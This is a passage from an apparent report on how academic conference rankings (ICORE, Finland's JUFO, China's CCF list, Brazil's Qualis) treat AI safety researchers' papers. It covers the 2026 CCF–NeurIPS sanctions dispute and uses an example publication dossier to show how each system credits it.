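Srinivas (2026) started *Core Rankings 2026*, a discussion about the changes among users of Lean, a well-known program for checking proofs. He counted at least seven conferences in verification, logic and theorem proving that the theory committee had moved from A to B, and none it had raised. CPP, another conference on machine-checked proofs, joined the list at B. The same committee raised two algorithms conferences from A to A* and lowered two smaller ones to B.

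ICORE's reasons relied a good deal on h-indices. In written feedback on ITP that participants in the discussion shared, ICORE described the area as "somewhat closed" and said this explained why even its leading researchers had lower h-indices than people in other subareas. Another participant reported that ICORE's feedback on FoSSaCS treated an h-index of 25 as the sign of a top programme committee member.

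The reasoning about ITP is odd because if h-indices are low throughout an area, they are poor evidence that one of its conferences has declined. Srinivas also rejected the description, pointing out that people come to ITP from programming languages, automated verification and, increasingly, mathematics. Another participant noted that h-indices in mathematics can be very low, so the mathematicians may have lowered ITP's figures.

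FoSSaCS had a similar problem. Barbara König of its steering committee said in a panel discussion at ETAPS, the group of conferences that includes FoSSaCS, that ICORE had assessed FoSSaCS both as a theory conference and as a software engineering conference (Gigante, *Conference Rankings, Transparency, and Community*, 2026). Theorists usually have lower h-indices than software engineers, so the second comparison would have counted against the conference.

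Critics also objected to the theory committee's membership. Srinivas said three of its six members worked on algorithms and complexity, while another participant counted four who worked on graph theory and related algorithms. Maurice ter Beek, a member of the ETAPS panel, said he had applied to join ICORE's committees and received no reply. These complaints do not show that the committee favoured its own field, and Srinivas said he was not suggesting it had. But a committee without a theorem-proving specialist would find it harder to judge whether an h-index was low for that area.

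The ETAPS panel's main complaint was a lack of transparency. This seems only partly fair, because ICORE publishes its decisions with reasons and, in the examples above, with the names of the people who made them. CSRankings discloses less when it leaves a conference out. It is less clear how ICORE's committees weigh citations against the standing of authors, or how far they adjust for differences between areas, so a conference may not be able to tell from the published reasons how to regain a lost A.

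The effect on safety research is probably limited. Researchers who prove properties of neural networks can submit much of their work to machine learning conferences or to CAV, a verification conference graded A*. Those who write machine-checked proofs have fewer alternatives, because CAV is not mainly about such proofs. A safety conference applying for a grade could also face the same difficulty as ITP if many of its authors and reviewers were early in their careers.

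### What formal-methods researchers thought

The association behind FM surveyed its field, received 80 anonymous responses, and published the results in April as *Conference Rankings and the FM Symposium* (2026). Of the responses, 71 came from academics, 49 from senior researchers and only 10 from junior ones, and 26 came from people who lived or worked in the United Kingdom. People who cared about the downgrade were presumably more likely to respond, so the results show the range of opinion more reliably than how common each opinion is.

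Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They strongly supported the view that FM is a flagship conference with a distinct character (average 4.6). They were divided over the importance of rankings, averaging 2.8 on whether ICORE grades influence where they submit papers and 3.0 on whether the community should ignore rankings.

In written comments, some respondents said that promotion often required A* papers, that doctoral students felt pressure to publish at highly ranked conferences even when these did not suit their work, and that grades affected travel money, grant applications and departments' willingness to invest in formal methods. Some also feared that a lower grade would lead to fewer submissions, less visibility and then another downgrade. Only 37 people left comments, and the published summary is an AI-generated draft that the association's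 board edited. It does not say how many people made each point, and because so few respondents were junior, much of what it reports about early careers may be second-hand.

The proposed remedies ranged from working with ICORE to boycotting it. Having representatives on ICORE's panels was fairly popular, averaging 3.8, but the board said it had already volunteered and been turned down without explanation. A separate ranking for formal methods was less popular, averaging only 2.6. Others wanted to persuade universities and funders to give the grades less weight, which the board thought worth considering but difficult.

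A boycott would be risky because a conference cannot simply leave the list. According to Formal Methods Europe, if organisers do not send the data ICORE requests, the committee uses what it has, which usually means a major downgrade. ICORE's figures for the 2026 round support much of this. Of the 34 conferences it required to be reviewed, six sent no data. Four of those fell from A to B, and the other two kept their A.

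The symposium has been meeting about every 18 months, which some respondents thought hurt its chances. It will meet every year from 2027, which may help. Another suggestion was to choose programme committee members with high h-indices, since ICORE asks for members' h-indices. Respondents disliked setting a minimum h-index (average rating 2.1) and preferred a committee that included early-career researchers, people from industry and a range of countries. As a compromise, the board is considering two tiers of reviewers, with senior researchers in the prominent posts and places kept for junior ones.

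### ICLR on Finland's list

Large and successful conferences can also wait a long time for recognition. Finland's JUFO list rates journals, conferences and book publishers from level 1 to level 3, the highest. ICLR began in 2012, and CORE had rated it A* by 2021, but it was still on JUFO's level 1 in the spring of 2026, while NeurIPS and ICML were on level 3.

The computer science panel moved ICLR to level 2 on 19 May 2026, according to JUFO's *Panel meeting (2) 19.5.2026* (2026). The minutes list the new classification as a preliminary proposal, so the change may not have been final. They also record level 2 for some conferences that were already on level 3, including FOCS, a leading theory conference, so ICLR's entry doesn't necessarily mean that the panel considers it weaker than NeurIPS.

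Researchers had sent in seven requests about ICLR since 2023, five for level 2 and two for level 3. One request compared h5-indices, which apply the h-index to the papers a venue published in the last five complete years. ICLR's was 362, close to NeurIPS's 371 and well above ICML's 272. Another pointed out that AAAI and AISTATS were on level 2, although machine learning researchers often sent papers there after the three main conferences had rejected them.

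Much of the delay was procedural. In November 2023 the panel postponed all requests for levels 2 and 3 until the next full review, which took place in 2026. It also could place no more than 66 conferences on the upper levels, the number already there. In the meantime, a paper at ICLR had the same level as one in an ordinary conference series.

Several of the requests cited ICLR's A* from CORE or its place on CSRankings, and a few requests for other conferences gave no argument except that CSRankings counted them. The panel left NAACL, a language-processing conference that CSRankings counts, on level 1, so it did not simply copy the site. Still, being missing from one list makes it harder to argue for adding a conference to another, which could affect SaTML and FAccT.

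The example dossier fares somewhat better under JUFO than under ICORE. A conference without its own entry gets the level of the series or publisher that issues its proceedings, and the general entries for ACM and IEEE are at level 1. The FAccT paper and the two SaTML papers would therefore presumably count at level 1, unless JUFO lists those conferences separately. Before the May decision, they would have had the same level as the researcher's ICLR paper.

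### Where the grades affect careers

Poland has the clearest link between ICORE grades and money. Its science evaluation commission, KEN (2023), adjusted conference points to 200 for an A*, 140 for an A, 70 for a B and 20 for a C. If the same scale applies to the 2026 grades, ITP's fall from A to B halves the points for a paper there. The commission's points can also be lower than ICORE intends. A conference with the National tag could be as good as a B, but the commission cut one German national conference from 70 points to 20, the same as a C.

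Marcin Pilipczuk, who took part in the Lean discussion, said that these points count toward a periodic evaluation of Polish institutions, which affects their funding. A Polish university would therefore have a financial reason to prefer candidates who publish at A* conferences. The example researcher's three A* papers would earn 200 points each, regardless of what the university's own machine learning experts thought of the other seven.

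The evidence is weaker elsewhere. Italian and Spanish societies help run ICORE, which suggests that the grades matter to their members but does not show how universities there use them. The ratings had an official role in Australia's ERA until it dropped them. Srinivas and the survey comments both say that the grades affect travel money, grant applications and young researchers' careers, but neither source usually names a country or shows a written rule. Participants at the 2026 ETAPS panel thought it was too early to know what effect the downgrade of FoSSaCS would have.

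ICORE probably matters less in the United States. Some survey respondents said that American researchers care more about particular conferences, such as CAV and POPL, and the written guidance at Colorado Springs and Washington State uses Google Scholar and CSRankings instead. An ICORE grade could therefore affect a safety researcher's job application in Poland a good deal but hardly affect one in the United States.

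## The China Computer Federation list and the 2026 dispute with NeurIPS

Many Chinese universities turn conference grades into credit, much as Poland does, but they take the grades from the China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society for computer scientists. The CCF publishes a list that grades conferences and journals from every area of computing as A, B or C. In March 2026 it threatened to remove NeurIPS from the list because of a rule about American sanctions, not because of the quality of the conference's papers.

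### How the federation sets its grades

The federation gives an A to a very small number of the world's top venues, a B to well-known venues of a high standard, and a C to venues that researchers internationally recognise as important. These definitions come from a rough English translation of the federation's 2013 text, Alibaba Cloud's *China Computer Society recommends international academic publications*. The federation also hoped the grades would encourage more Chinese researchers to break into the A venues. In a preface to the same edition, CCF (2013) cautioned that the list was for reference and expressed only the federation's own view, which other computer scientists might not share.

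The 2015 revision took a year. CCF collected nominations, asked its technical committees for their priorities, had experts in each field review the proposals, and held an anonymous vote. Ten more conferences rose to A, eleven rose to B, 23 joined at C, and no venue was downgraded. An anonymous vote gives outsiders less to examine than the reasons ICORE publishes.

The 2019 edition changed little. According to Xinzhiyuan's *2019版CCF推荐国际学术会议和期刊目录发布!*, the federation counted only full papers and excluded short papers, demonstrations and workshop papers. In artificial intelligence, it added only NLPCC, its own conference on language processing, and graded it C. ICLR, by then one of the three main machine learning conferences, still had no grade. Users of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, complained. One wanted ICLR and the learning theory conference COLT graded A, and the general AI conferences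 AAAI and IJCAI moved down to B.

Work on the next edition, known as the 2022 edition, began in January 2021, and the federation released it on 8 March 2023. It added 19 conferences and 19 journals and raised the grades of six conferences and three journals, according to Jishuzhan's *人工智能领域CCF推荐国际学术刊物最新目录(全)*, a copy of the AI tables on a Chinese site for programmers. It again omitted ICLR. Between full revisions the federation makes only small corrections. It received seven requests for updates and approved changes for four conferences, according to its name-change notice, *中国计算机学会推荐国际学术会议和期刊目录部分期刊、会议更名通知* (2024).

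### The 2026 edition

ICLR now has an A and IJCAI has fallen to B, according to Jishuzhan's *CCF评级AI方向整理*, a newer transcription of the tables for AI and human–computer interaction. The AI section still has seven A conferences, as it did in 2019, because ICLR took IJCAI's place. The transcription has no date or edition number, but a conference tracker also shows IJCAI's fall. MyHuiban's *IJCAI 2026* page listed the conference as CCF A in December 2025 and as B by June 2026. The page still listed an A* from ICORE and the top grade from Qualis, the Brazilian system.

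The CCF list also ranks the smaller machine learning conferences lower than ICORE does. COLT has a B instead of an A*, UAI has a B instead of an A, and AISTATS has a C instead of an A.

None of the conferences closest to AI safety (SaTML, FAccT, AIES and COLM) appears in either table. The transcription leaves out the security table, where SaTML would fit best, and the interdisciplinary table, which might suit FAccT or AIES, so any of those three could still have a grade there. SaTML and COLM were too new for the 2022 edition. FAccT was old enough, but it would have been an odd fit for the interdisciplinary table, because most of the A and B grades in an earlier version, copied in *中国计算机学会推荐国际学术会议*, went to conferences on biomedical and real-time computing.

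The example dossier does better under the new edition:

| Papers | Venue | 2022 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NeurIPS | A | A |
| 2 | ICLR | No grade | A |
| 3 | ICML | A | A |
| 4 and 5 | SaTML | No grade | None in the AI table |
| 6 | FAccT | Presumably no grade | None in the AI or human–computer interaction table |
| 7 | TMLR | No grade | None in the AI table |
| 8 to 10 | Workshops | No grade | No grade |

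The researcher goes from two A papers to three without writing anything new. Paper 8 gets no credit, as under CSRankings and ICORE. The CCF list gives researchers who write FAccT papers two alternatives that are not in CSRankings' main AI and security areas. CHI and CSCW, conferences on how people use computers, are both rated A and publish work on the social effects of automated systems.

### How universities use the grades

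Universities have written the list into their rules even though the federation cautioned that it was only for reference. The University of Shanghai for Science and Technology's catalogue of grades for research papers, *科研学术论文分级目录*, grades a paper at a CCF A conference as A1, the top level, which also includes papers in the highest zone of Science Citation Index (SCI) journals. A paper at a B conference is graded A2, and one at a C conference A3. The conference paper must also be indexed in one of three citation databases. If the university applies the current list, IJCAI's fall to B moves its papers from A1 to A2.

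South China Normal University has a similar catalogue, with A conferences in the first tier and B conferences in the second. It also sorts policy reports, art exhibitions and sports results into tiers, so administrators can compare faculty from different fields without knowing those fields.

Changzhou University assigns performance points to papers and grants. A paper at one of the top CCF A conferences listed in the university's appendix earns 5,000 points, as does a paper in the highest zone of SCI journals. A paper in the second zone earns 2,000, a paper in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* earns 100,000, and a funded general project from the provincial education department earns 1,000. If NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are all in the appendix, the example researcher's three papers earn 15,000 points, the same as fifteen of those provincial projects. If ICLR were not rated A, the total would be 10,000.

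Some universities have tied their rules to the latest edition of the CCF list. Peking University's *北京大学智能学科推荐重要期刊和会议列表*, a list of recommended venues in intelligence science, includes all A and B venues from the latest CCF edition and adds others, many of them in psychology and neuroscience. The Zhejiang University of Finance and Economics' *浙江财经大学中外文学术期刊定级管理办法* (2024) bases its own levels for journals and conferences on the latest CCF grades. This saves the university from judging hundreds of venues itself, but it also lets the federation's decisions change the university's rules without a university vote.

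Degree rules can work in the same way, although the clearest example involves a university's own list. Tsinghua University's *清华大学计算机学科群推荐学术会议和期刊列表* (2019) grades venues A or B. A committee responsible for computing degrees approved it that August to accompany the basic research requirements for students. The committee drew on researchers' opinions and publication statistics, and it encourages students to try the A venues first. A student under such a rule has a strong reason to avoid an unlisted safety conference, and a supervisor who co-authors the paper has to consider that even if the supervisor's own position is secure.

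Other societies publish lists too. The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence ranks both ICLR and COLT as A, so a researcher's ICLR paper could have had a top grade from one national society and no grade from another. Universities differed in which list counted. The documents above show what credit a paper can earn, but they contain little about how committees combine that credit with letters, interviews or teaching.

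### The dispute with NeurIPS

On 23 March 2026 the foundation that runs NeurIPS released that year's conference handbook. The handbook explicitly tied submissions to American sanctions for the first time, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The foundation stated that it could not provide services, including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations. The handbook linked to a US government search tool that covers many kinds of restriction, so the ban appeared to include any organisation the tool returned.

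That would have been a large group. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) reports that US agencies have placed sanctions of various kinds on Huawei, the drone maker DJI, the Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University, among others. The Chinese newspaper Global Times put the total at 873 Chinese entities, while the news magazine The Wire China wrote of dozens.

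The CCF responded on 25 March by accusing NeurIPS of politicising academic exchange and demanding equal rights for all institutions. It also called on Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for the conference and submitting papers to it. The federation said it would remove NeurIPS from the CCF list if the conference did not correct the rule. On 26 March the Chinese Association of Automation made a similar call and, as Global Times reported, announced plans to remove NeurIPS from its own list of recommended conferences. The China Society of Image and Graphics protested the same day.

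On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest professional body for scientists and engineers, stopped accepting applications for money to attend NeurIPS 2026. It also decided that researchers could no longer use papers from that conference as representative achievements when applying for CAST projects. According to CAST's *Statement* (2026), the decision covers only its own projects, though some news reports made it sound like a general refusal to recognise the papers. CAST adds that it will still accept the academic influence of a paper if a national society has evaluated it fairly.

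NeurIPS reversed its policy later that day. Baptista reported for Reuters that the restriction would again apply only to organisations and people on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), which the government often uses against militants and drug traffickers. NeurIPS (2026) apologised and said that a miscommunication with its lawyers had led it to link to a tool covering far more than the law required it to enforce. It said that it had never intended to go further than the law, and that its policy matched those of the ACM and its counterpart in electrical engineering, the IEEE.

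### What stayed in force

NeurIPS withdrew the broad link but kept a sanctions clause, which was still on its site in early September. The clause, in *Institutional Eligibility*, bars submissions from any SDN and from any person or institution that the foundation reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with one. Global Times had quoted almost the same words from the original handbook, so the link seems to have been the main thing that changed. Researchers at universities under other American restrictions can submit, but those employed by an SDN cannot.

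The federation did not carry out its threat, which was conditional on NeurIPS refusing to change the rule. NeurIPS still has an A in Jishuzhan's transcription. In June, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *CCF推荐的国际学术会议*, a faculty page that tracks deadlines, also listed it among the A conferences. The reports from March and April do not mention whether the federation ended its call for a boycott, or whether the automation society completed or dropped its plan to delist the conference.

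CAST kept its decision after the apology. The Wire China reported in April that Chinese researchers were still arguing about whether to submit. The deadline for full papers was 6 May, less than six weeks after the apology. One researcher found the choice difficult partly because his co-authors, who worked in different countries, universities and companies, faced different constraints. A scientist who had overseen reviews as a NeurIPS area chair said many of his peers had decided not to submit. They feared that people in China would consider a NeurIPS paper "politically incorrect" and that this would harm their careers.

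These two anonymous accounts do not show how many people stayed away, but they describe a loss that could occur even though NeurIPS kept its A rating. This is because a researcher cannot be sure how a hiring committee will treat a paper some years later, and a national body had just shown that it was willing to discount one year's papers. NeurIPS also had much to lose. An analysis cited by The Wire China found that China had overtaken the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025, with Tsinghua replacing Google as the largest contributor.

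Delisting would have affected people who had nothing to do with the dispute. Paper 1 in the example dossier passed the same review as every other main-track paper of its year. If the federation removed NeurIPS from the current list and a university applied the new version to old papers, the researcher would have two A papers instead of three. Under the 2022 edition, which gave ICLR no grade, the same removal would have left only the ICML paper. A university could avoid this by using the list in force when the paper appeared, but a rule that refers only to the "latest" list leaves unclear which edition applies.

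Safety researchers would lose more than many of their colleagues if one of the three general machine learning conferences were removed from the list. A computer vision researcher can also publish at CVPR and ICCV, which are both rated A. A safety researcher whose natural alternatives are SaTML, FAccT and TMLR depends heavily on the general machine learning conferences for an A. General AI conferences such as AAAI would soften the loss if they accepted the work.

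The March dispute had precedents. Wang's *中国学术界的这次集体发声意义深远*, an opinion article defending the Chinese societies' protest, cites the IEEE's 2019 restrictions on reviewers from Huawei and an accusation that NeurIPS turned away accepted papers by Russian researchers in 2025 because of their institutions. The article is openly partisan, but its examples suggest that authors may face such rules again.

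### The campaign against counting papers

The Chinese government has been trying since 2018 to make universities rely less on publication counts. That year several ministries and national academies began a campaign against the "four onlys", or judging researchers only by their papers, job titles, degrees and awards. In 2020 the education and science ministries told universities not to base appointments and promotions directly on SCI paper counts and related indicators, and to stop paying rewards based on them. Reviewers were to focus on the content of a few representative works.

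There is little evidence that practice has changed. In training slides for authors, Sichuan University Library (2023) acknowledged the campaign but said that judging papers by their journals was still the main method of academic evaluation in China. The librarians' reason was that better journals tend to publish better papers. One library's slides can't show what happens across Chinese universities, but librarians who advise authors on where to publish have good reason to know what their own university rewards.

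University rules also still base credit on venue. Zhejiang University of Finance and Economics kept a six-level scale for journals when it revised its system in August 2024, six years into the campaign. Changzhou's rules change which venues earn the most credit by giving a paper in a leading Chinese journal the same 5,000 points as one at a top CCF conference, which fits the government's wish for more good research to appear in China.

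The dispute has given some researchers a new reason to want reform. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the NeurIPS 2026 organising committee, called for a healthier and more equal system of evaluation and wrote that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others", according to The Wire China. National scientific bodies, including CAST, have asked organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make them more competitive. Stronger domestic conferences would make Chinese researchers less dependent on decisions made in California, but universities could still grade papers by the conference that accepted them.

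CAST's decision shows that a system of representative works can still include a rule about venues. Applicants for CAST projects submit selected achievements, as the reformers wanted, but CAST ruled out every NeurIPS 2026 paper before anyone had read it. The exception for papers that a national society has evaluated is closer to the aim of the reform, because someone has to judge the paper itself.

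## Qualis: venue grades in Brazil

Brazil is attempting a reform much like China's. For more than twenty years CAPES, the federal agency for graduate education, graded journals and conferences under its Qualis system. For papers published from 2025 to 2028, it wants to classify the articles themselves. In computer science the change may be small, because committees can still grade an article by the journal that published it.

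### Judging programmes, then people

CAPES introduced Qualis in 1998 to help it assess master's and doctoral programmes. The programmes report far more publications than a committee could read, so CAPES grades the venues and infers a paper's quality from its venue. CAPES's *Documento Técnico Qualis Periódico* describes this as indirect assessment.

The computing committee grades conferences as well as journals. Cáceres (2018) wrote in *Relevância e Caminhos para a Classificação de Eventos Científicos* that the committee's work on grading conferences had begun more than 15 years earlier. By 2019 the committee was dealing with 1,552 conferences.

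The committee has also warned that its criteria are meant for programmes and are "in principle" inadequate for evaluating individual researchers (CAPES, *Relatório do Qualis Periódicos e Eventos Científicos*, 2019). One reason is that it considers only conferences where Brazilian programmes published during the assessment period, plus any that experts nominate. This works for a programme, because the list covers the places where its members published. But an applicant from abroad may have papers at good conferences that have no grade only because no Brazilian programme published there in those years and no expert nominated them.

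Universities apply the grades to individuals anyway:

- The Federal University of São João del-Rei attached the Qualis tables to its 2021 call for computer science faculty to renew their places in its graduate programme (UFSJ's *Edital Recredenciamento* (2021)).
- The Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul takes candidates' Qualis A2 papers into account when it ranks them for a postdoctoral post. Under UFRGS's *Edital PIPD PPGC N⁰001 2026* (2026), only the five candidates with the best CV scores go on to present their work.
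- The Federal University of Goiás gives applicants one point for a full paper at a conference without a Qualis grade, apparently up to a maximum of two. In UFG's *Anexo II Critérios de Pontuação do Currículo Lattes CNPq*, a semester of teaching also earns one point, but the maximum there is eight.

Under the Goiás rule, if neither SaTML nor FAccT had a grade, the example researcher's three papers at those conferences would earn two points in total, the same as two semesters of teaching. None of these documents covers hiring professors, though the one from São João del-Rei affects which professors can supervise graduate students.

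### From an h5-index to a grade

CAPES's *Relatório da Comissão de Qualis Eventos* describes the procedure for 2017–2020. To get a grade, a conference had to fit the field, be recognised by a scientific society and have a representative programme committee. It also had to review full papers, publish them in proceedings and register them in a digital library. A non-archival workshop does not meet the proceedings requirement.

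The committee then found each conference's h5-index for papers published from 2016 to 2020, using Google Scholar's figure where available and otherwise calculating it with a browser plug-in. To set the conference thresholds, it used the median h5-index of the journals in each grade. The journals' grades came from their percentile in a citation database.

| Grade | Lowest h5-index for a conference | Lowest percentile for a journal |
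|---|---|---|
| A1 | 35 | 87.5 |
| A2 | 25 | 75 |
| A3 | 20 | 62.5 |
| A4 | 15 | 50 |
| B1 | 12 | 37.5 |
| B2 | 9 | 25 |
| B3 | 6 | 12.5 |
| B4 | Above 0 | Below 12.5 |

Specialist committees of the Brazilian Computer Society could then raise a conference's grade by naming it among the top 10 or top 20 in their subfield. A top-10 conference rose two grades and a top-20 conference rose one, but neither could rise above A3 this way. An international conference therefore needed a high h5-index to get an A1 or A2.

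The committee also favoured the society's own main conferences as an incentive. It gave a minimum grade of A4 to those at least 20 years old and B1 to those at least 10 years old.

Even a conference that specialists named as a top one got only a B3 if it had no h5-index. This may explain why ICFP and OOPSLA, two leading programming languages conferences, have a B3. Both publish their papers through a journal, which can leave the conference itself without an h5-index.

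Inconsistent conference names also caused errors. Researchers type the names into their CVs by hand, so the committee matched different versions automatically and asked programmes to check some of the results. The data mining conference KDD still appeared on the list twice, graded A1 as "KDD" and B4 as "SIGKDD".

### How size affects the h5-index

A conference's h5-index cannot be higher than the number of papers it published in the five years the index covers. This puts small and new conferences at a disadvantage, however often researchers cite their papers.

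Suppose a new conference has published only 22 papers, each with 80 citations. Its h5-index is 22, because the index can't exceed the number of papers, so it gets an A3. A hypothetical large conference with 2,000 papers, of which 40 have 50 citations each and the rest have two, has an h5-index of 40 and gets an A1, even though its papers average about three citations, compared with 80 at the small conference.

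Real conferences are rarely so lopsided, but size also matters when the papers are equally good. Suppose that at each of two conferences, 20% of the papers have at least 20 citations and 10% have at least 35. If one conference has 100 papers, 20 of them have at least 20 citations, so its h5-index is 20 and it gets an A3. If the other has 400 papers, 40 of them have at least 35 citations, so its h5-index is at least 35 and it gets an A1. In general, the h5-index is the largest h for which

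number of papers × share of papers with at least h citations ≥ h

so a larger conference can reach a higher h with the same quality of paper.

A conference needs at least 35 papers in five years to have any chance of an A1. One that only just met ICORE's condition of ten papers at each of three meetings would have 30, and could get an A2 at best. Papers at new conferences have also had little time to collect citations. Support from specialists can partly make up for this, for example by raising a conference with an h5-index of 12 from B1 to A3. It would not raise the grade of the hypothetical conference with 22 papers, which already has an A3.

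### Grades for the example dossier

The Pontifical Catholic University of Paraná hosts a copy of the full 2017–2020 list. It gives these results for the example dossier:

| Papers | Venue | Qualis grade, 2017–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NeurIPS | A1 |
| 2 | ICLR | A1 |
| 3 | ICML | A1 |
| 4 and 5 | SaTML | None (first met in 2023) |
| 6 | FAccT | No entry |
| 7 | TMLR | None (founded in 2022) |
| 8 to 10 | Workshops | None |

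The researcher gets credit for the same three papers as under CSRankings and ICORE. FAccT's absence is less certain than the table suggests, because copies of the list differ. The copy that the Federal University of Pará (UFPA) uses in doctoral admissions includes MICCAI, a medical imaging conference missing from the Paraná copy.

AIES has a much higher grade under Qualis (A2) than under ICORE (C). Since specialists could not raise a conference above A3, AIES presumably got the A2 through its h5-index, which would have been between 25 and 34. If the FAccT paper had appeared at AIES, the researcher would have a fourth paper with a high grade.

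A1 venues are also fairly easy to find. An h5-index of 35 earns a conference an A1, the same grade as NeurIPS, whose more recent h5-index is 371. AISTATS, COLT and UAI all have an A1, though AISTATS has a C on the Chinese list. In security, NDSS and the smaller ASIACCS have an A1, while ACSAC and ESORICS have an A2. The two SaTML papers would have earned good grades at any of these. The three formal-methods conferences that ICORE moved down to B (FM, FoSSaCS and ITP) all have an A3, the highest grade that specialists could give.

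Qualis also grades some workshops that publish proceedings. For example, papers at the CVPR and ICCV computer vision workshops count as B3. Paper 8's workshop did not publish proceedings, so it has no grade.

The computing committee has since produced a list for 2021–2024, which the Federal University of Goiás refers to in its *Anexo II Formulário de pontuação de currículo*. A working group recommended keeping the 2017–2020 procedures for that period (CAPES, 2025). If the committee followed this advice, SaTML's h5-index would depend on papers from just two meetings, in 2023 and 2024.

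### What replaces Qualis

In October 2024 CAPES's scientific council approved a new approach for 2025–2028. Its main idea was to classify the article rather than its venue, according to an agency circular quoted in *O Fim do Qualis Periódicos* (2024), an editorial in a Brazilian management journal. *The New Scientific Production Assessment Procedures Implemented by CAPES* reports that CAPES published its last Qualis list of journals in January 2026 and used it only for papers from 2021 to 2024.

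CAPES now offers its committees three methods, which it set out in slides hosted by the Federal University of Paraná (UFPR (2025)):

- **Grading by journal.** The article gets a grade from A1 to A8 based on its journal's citation figures. Committees can also consider editorial standards and give extra weight to good Brazilian journals.
- **Grading by the article's own record.** The article gets a grade on the same scale from its citations, its field-normalised citation count or the attention it has received online.
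- **Reading the article.** Reviewers judge the conceptual advance, impact and relevance of works that a programme has selected, on a five-point scale from very good to insufficient.

Each committee can combine these methods as it likes. The aims stated in UFPR's *Qualis quantis e o futuro* (2025) include bringing Brazil into line with the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which opposes judging articles by their journals, and correcting the distortions that arise when highly ranked journals publish unimportant articles. However, a committee that relied mainly on grading by journal would be evaluating articles much as before.

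Computing seems to be close to that position. The clearest evidence is the publication requirements for graduate students at the Fluminense Federal University, UFF (2026), which take their grades from the computing committee's rules for 2025–2028. A journal article gets its grade from the journal's percentile in Scopus or Web of Science, whichever is higher. The percentile thresholds are the same as in the 2017–2020 edition, and only the names of the lower grades have changed, from B1–B4 to A5–A8.

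For a conference paper, the university uses either the conference's grade in "Qualis Conferências 2025" or its h5-index on Google Scholar, whichever gives the better result. The previous requirements, UFF (2025), used the 2020 list, so the university adopted newer conference grades after CAPES had announced the end of Qualis for journals. The conference rule may be the university's own rather than the committee's, and it could help SaTML and FAccT, because a conference missing from the list might still get a grade from its h5-index.

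The use of grades has survived in other fields too. In January 2026 the nursing journal Revista de Enfermagem da UFJF posted a notice, *Esclarecimentos sobre o Qualis Periódicos e a Avaliação da CAPES (2025–2028)* (2026), explaining that CAPES would no longer use Qualis and that there was no longer an official classification of journals. On the site, the notice's title is followed by the journal's name and its grade, A5.

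### What article grades would mean for safety papers

If articles were graded on their own record, a paper at an ungraded safety conference could earn a grade. If one of the SaTML papers had 310 citations, it could earn an A1, whereas it would have earned nothing under the 2017–2020 list. The two papers actually have 22 and 9 citations, so their grades would depend on how often researchers cited similar papers from the same year.

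Paper 8 might still get no credit. If computing continues to require published proceedings, a non-archival workshop paper would not qualify, however many citations it had. Databases that calculate field-normalised counts also tend to omit such papers. The researcher could publish an extended version at a conference, but, as with preprints, many of the citations would probably stay with the earlier version.

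Having reviewers read the article would suit a paper whose importance is clear to specialists before it gathers citations. Computing has a partial precedent in CAPES's *Documento de Área* (2019), which asked programmes to single out their main publications so that quantity would not outweigh quality. But reviewers read only the selected works, and a programme with many NeurIPS papers may not select one from SaTML.

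Any benefit would also go to the programme first. The researcher would gain only if universities changed how they score individual CVs. They have some reason not to, because a selection committee can look up a conference's grade in seconds, while comparing each paper's citations with those of similar papers takes much longer.

Recent papers are also difficult to grade by citations. CAPES plans to issue the regulations for the 2025–2028 assessment in January 2029, when papers from 2028 will be about a year old at most and many will have few citations. Normalising by year makes comparison with older papers fairer, but when most papers have one or two citations, one more can change a grade.

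A book chapter, *A Qualis e o Cientista Influencer*, warns that the new measures encourage the "influencer scientist" by counting views and citations, and attributes this partly to the poor information resources of universities in some regions. Safety researchers might do fairly well under such measures, since many already post preprints and discuss their work on public forums. But their scores would then reflect publicity and be weak evidence of the quality of their papers.

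Letting each committee choose its own methods may also make grades hard to compare across fields again. Before the 2017–2020 edition, the same journal could have different grades in different fields, and CAPES introduced a single grade for each journal partly to make the results comparable. Under the new rules, the computing committee could grade a paper on AI regulation by a computer scientist and a lawyer based on where it appeared, while the law committee could give it a different grade based on its citations.

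## Safety conferences and machine learning workshops in a publication record

Venue lists give little or no credit to seven of the ten papers in the example dossier. Four of the seven passed full peer review at SaTML, FAccT and TMLR. The other three appeared at workshops, where review is usually lighter. Someone who scans the CV for famous conferences could easily treat all seven alike.

### Conferences and journals that publish safety work

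| Venue | Began | Recent figures | Archival | Safety work it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaTML | 2023 | 1,026 pages of proceedings in 2025 | Yes | Attacks, defences, privacy, verification |
| FAccT | 2018 | Accepted 325 of 985 papers in 2026 (33%) | Authors choose | Evaluations, accountability, law and policy |
| AIES | 2018 | Accepted 238 of 748 papers in 2025 (32%) | Yes | Governance, ethics, studies of model behaviour |
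| TMLR | 2022 | 64 papers in the NeurIPS 2026 journal track | Yes | Any topic in machine learning |
| NeurIPS workshops | New selection each year | Accepted 102 of 454 proposals in 2026 (22%) | Usually not | Depends on the workshop |

SaTML is the closest of the three conferences to technical safety research. The call for papers that IEEE circulated for the fourth meeting, in Munich in 2026, invites work on new attacks and defences, verification, interpretability and "secure and safe machine learning in practice". According to dblp's *Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML)*, IEEE published the proceedings of the first three meetings. The *2025 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML 2025)* (2025) fills two volumes. If each paper averaged 15 to 20 pages, including references and appendices, they would contain roughly 50 to 70 papers, which would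 make SaTML much smaller than FAccT or AIES.

FAccT began as FAT* in 2018, and the ACM has published its proceedings since 2019. FAccT's *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency* describes it as a computer science conference that also draws on law, the social sciences and the humanities. Evaluation was the largest of its six focus areas in 2026, with 115 of the 325 accepted papers, while law and policy had 30. A study of how to test a model for dangerous behaviour could fit well there, but a mathematical paper on alignment probably would not.

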